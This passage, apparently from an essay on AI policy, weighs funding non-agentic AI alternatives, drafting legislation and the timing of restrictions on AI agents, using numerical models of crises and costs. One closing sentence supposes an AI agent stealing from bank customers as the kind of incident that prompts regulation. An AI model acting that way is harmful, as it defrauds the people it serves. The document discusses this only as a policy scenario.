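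A restriction can also last too long. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the danger of creating superintelligent AI with the dangers people face while waiting for it, including those from other new technologies. Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.25, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. If each year of waiting adds 0.3 points of other risk that a safe superintelligence could have prevented, governments should end the delay after two years. According to the paper, even one extra year might help, but delaying for hundreds or thousands of years probably wouldn't be wise.

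People who disagree about restricting AI agents may still agree about funding alternatives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests using some of the effort that goes into improving science to reduce the risks from new technologies. This would slow other progress only by drawing on the same limited money and effort. The paper compares this approach with climate policy, where a government can lower taxes to encourage economic growth and subsidise renewable energy at the same time. A government could likewise pay for non-agentic AI without limiting agents, and decide later whether to limit them.

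### Paying for better laws instead

Funders might do more good by spending the money on drafting laws. A team of lawyers costs far less than a large AI system, and Friedman's advice to keep ideas ready for a crisis applies to bills as well as software.

In the combined model, legislators restrict agents after 30 per cent of crises if there is no alternative. If a well-drafted bill raised this to 50 per cent, then with a 40 per cent chance of a crisis, 8 per cent of futures would move from 30 points to 40. The bill would therefore be worth 0.8 points, much less than the 7.2 from building the alternative. But if the bill cost $2 million and the alternative cost $200 million, the bill would achieve about eleven times as much per dollar.

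This doesn't mean a funder should spend the whole $200 million on bills. A second team of lawyers would add less than the first, and the hundredth would add almost nothing. The two projects also make each other more valuable. If the alternative already existed and a good bill raised the chance of adoption from 70 to 90 per cent, the bill would move the same 8 per cent of futures from 30 points to 60. The bill would then be worth 2.4 points, three times as much as before.

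Drafting also matters because a careless law could ban the alternative too, as the Sanders–Casar bill might. If half of the restrictions that might pass had this flaw, a restricted world with the alternative would score an average of 50 instead of 60. The gain in the combined model would fall from 7.2 to 4.4, even if legislators were just as willing to act. A clause that allowed systems like Scientist AI would restore the lost 2.8, and a good lawyer might be able to write it in a few weeks. It would be harder to stop companies from using the clause to run agents under another name.

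Congress now has draft bills, so another general one would probably add little, but more specialised work still looks useful. For example, comparing Lieu's kill switch bill with the facts of the Hugging Face attack could have shown that the bill might not apply to it.

### How a funder should choose

A funder who believes the crisis-driven model should build alternatives for the industries where a harmful incident is most likely, since the restrictions will probably come there, and should prioritize speed over winning over legislators. A bank that might lose its agents has its own reason to pay for a replacement, so charitable money may be more useful for things that no single bank would provide, such as public tests that compare the replacements.

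Under the cost-driven model, the best project is one that lowers the cost of restricting agents to a level legislators will accept, which may be very different from the one that saves the most money. Suppose legislators will accept a cost of 2, and restricting agents would cost 3 in building permits and 30 in software development. One project would cut the permit cost to 1.5, and another would cut the software cost to 15. The software project saves ten times as much, but legislators still won't restrict coding agents, while the permit project makes a rule possible. If restrictions were equally likely in both fields whatever they cost, as they might be after a large enough crisis, the software project would be much better.

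The funder would also need to show legislators that the cost had fallen, by paying for independent trials in real offices and publishing the costs. It may help if at least one company could profit from selling the alternative, as DuPont hoped to from its CFC substitutes, because that company will then lobby for the rule.

Under the combined model, it makes sense to split the money between the alternative, the bill that would use it, and people who can investigate incidents quickly. An incident that nobody can explain may pass without a response, so good investigators could turn more incidents into policy windows without causing more harm.

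The value of another donation also depends on how much funding LawZero already has. LawZero had raised US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million after a later grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. (Be Giant puts the launch figure at $40 million.) A $10 million gift would have increased that total by more than a quarter. If Canada and Germany pay everything they have offered, the same gift would add only a few per cent, so a private funder may now do more good by supporting a different approach or testing LawZero's claims independently.

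Someone who thinks the crisis-driven and cost-driven models are equally likely can average their gains of 4 and 8 to get 6. Learning which model was right would change that estimate by a third. It could also change which project to choose, as it does between permits and software. A funder who can't decide between the models may do well to start with checking bank transfers. An agent that stole from customers would create the kind of crisis that leads to new rules, and banks already have software that a developer could improve. If clerks had to approve only the riskiest transfers, a limit on banks' agents might also be cheap enough to pass.
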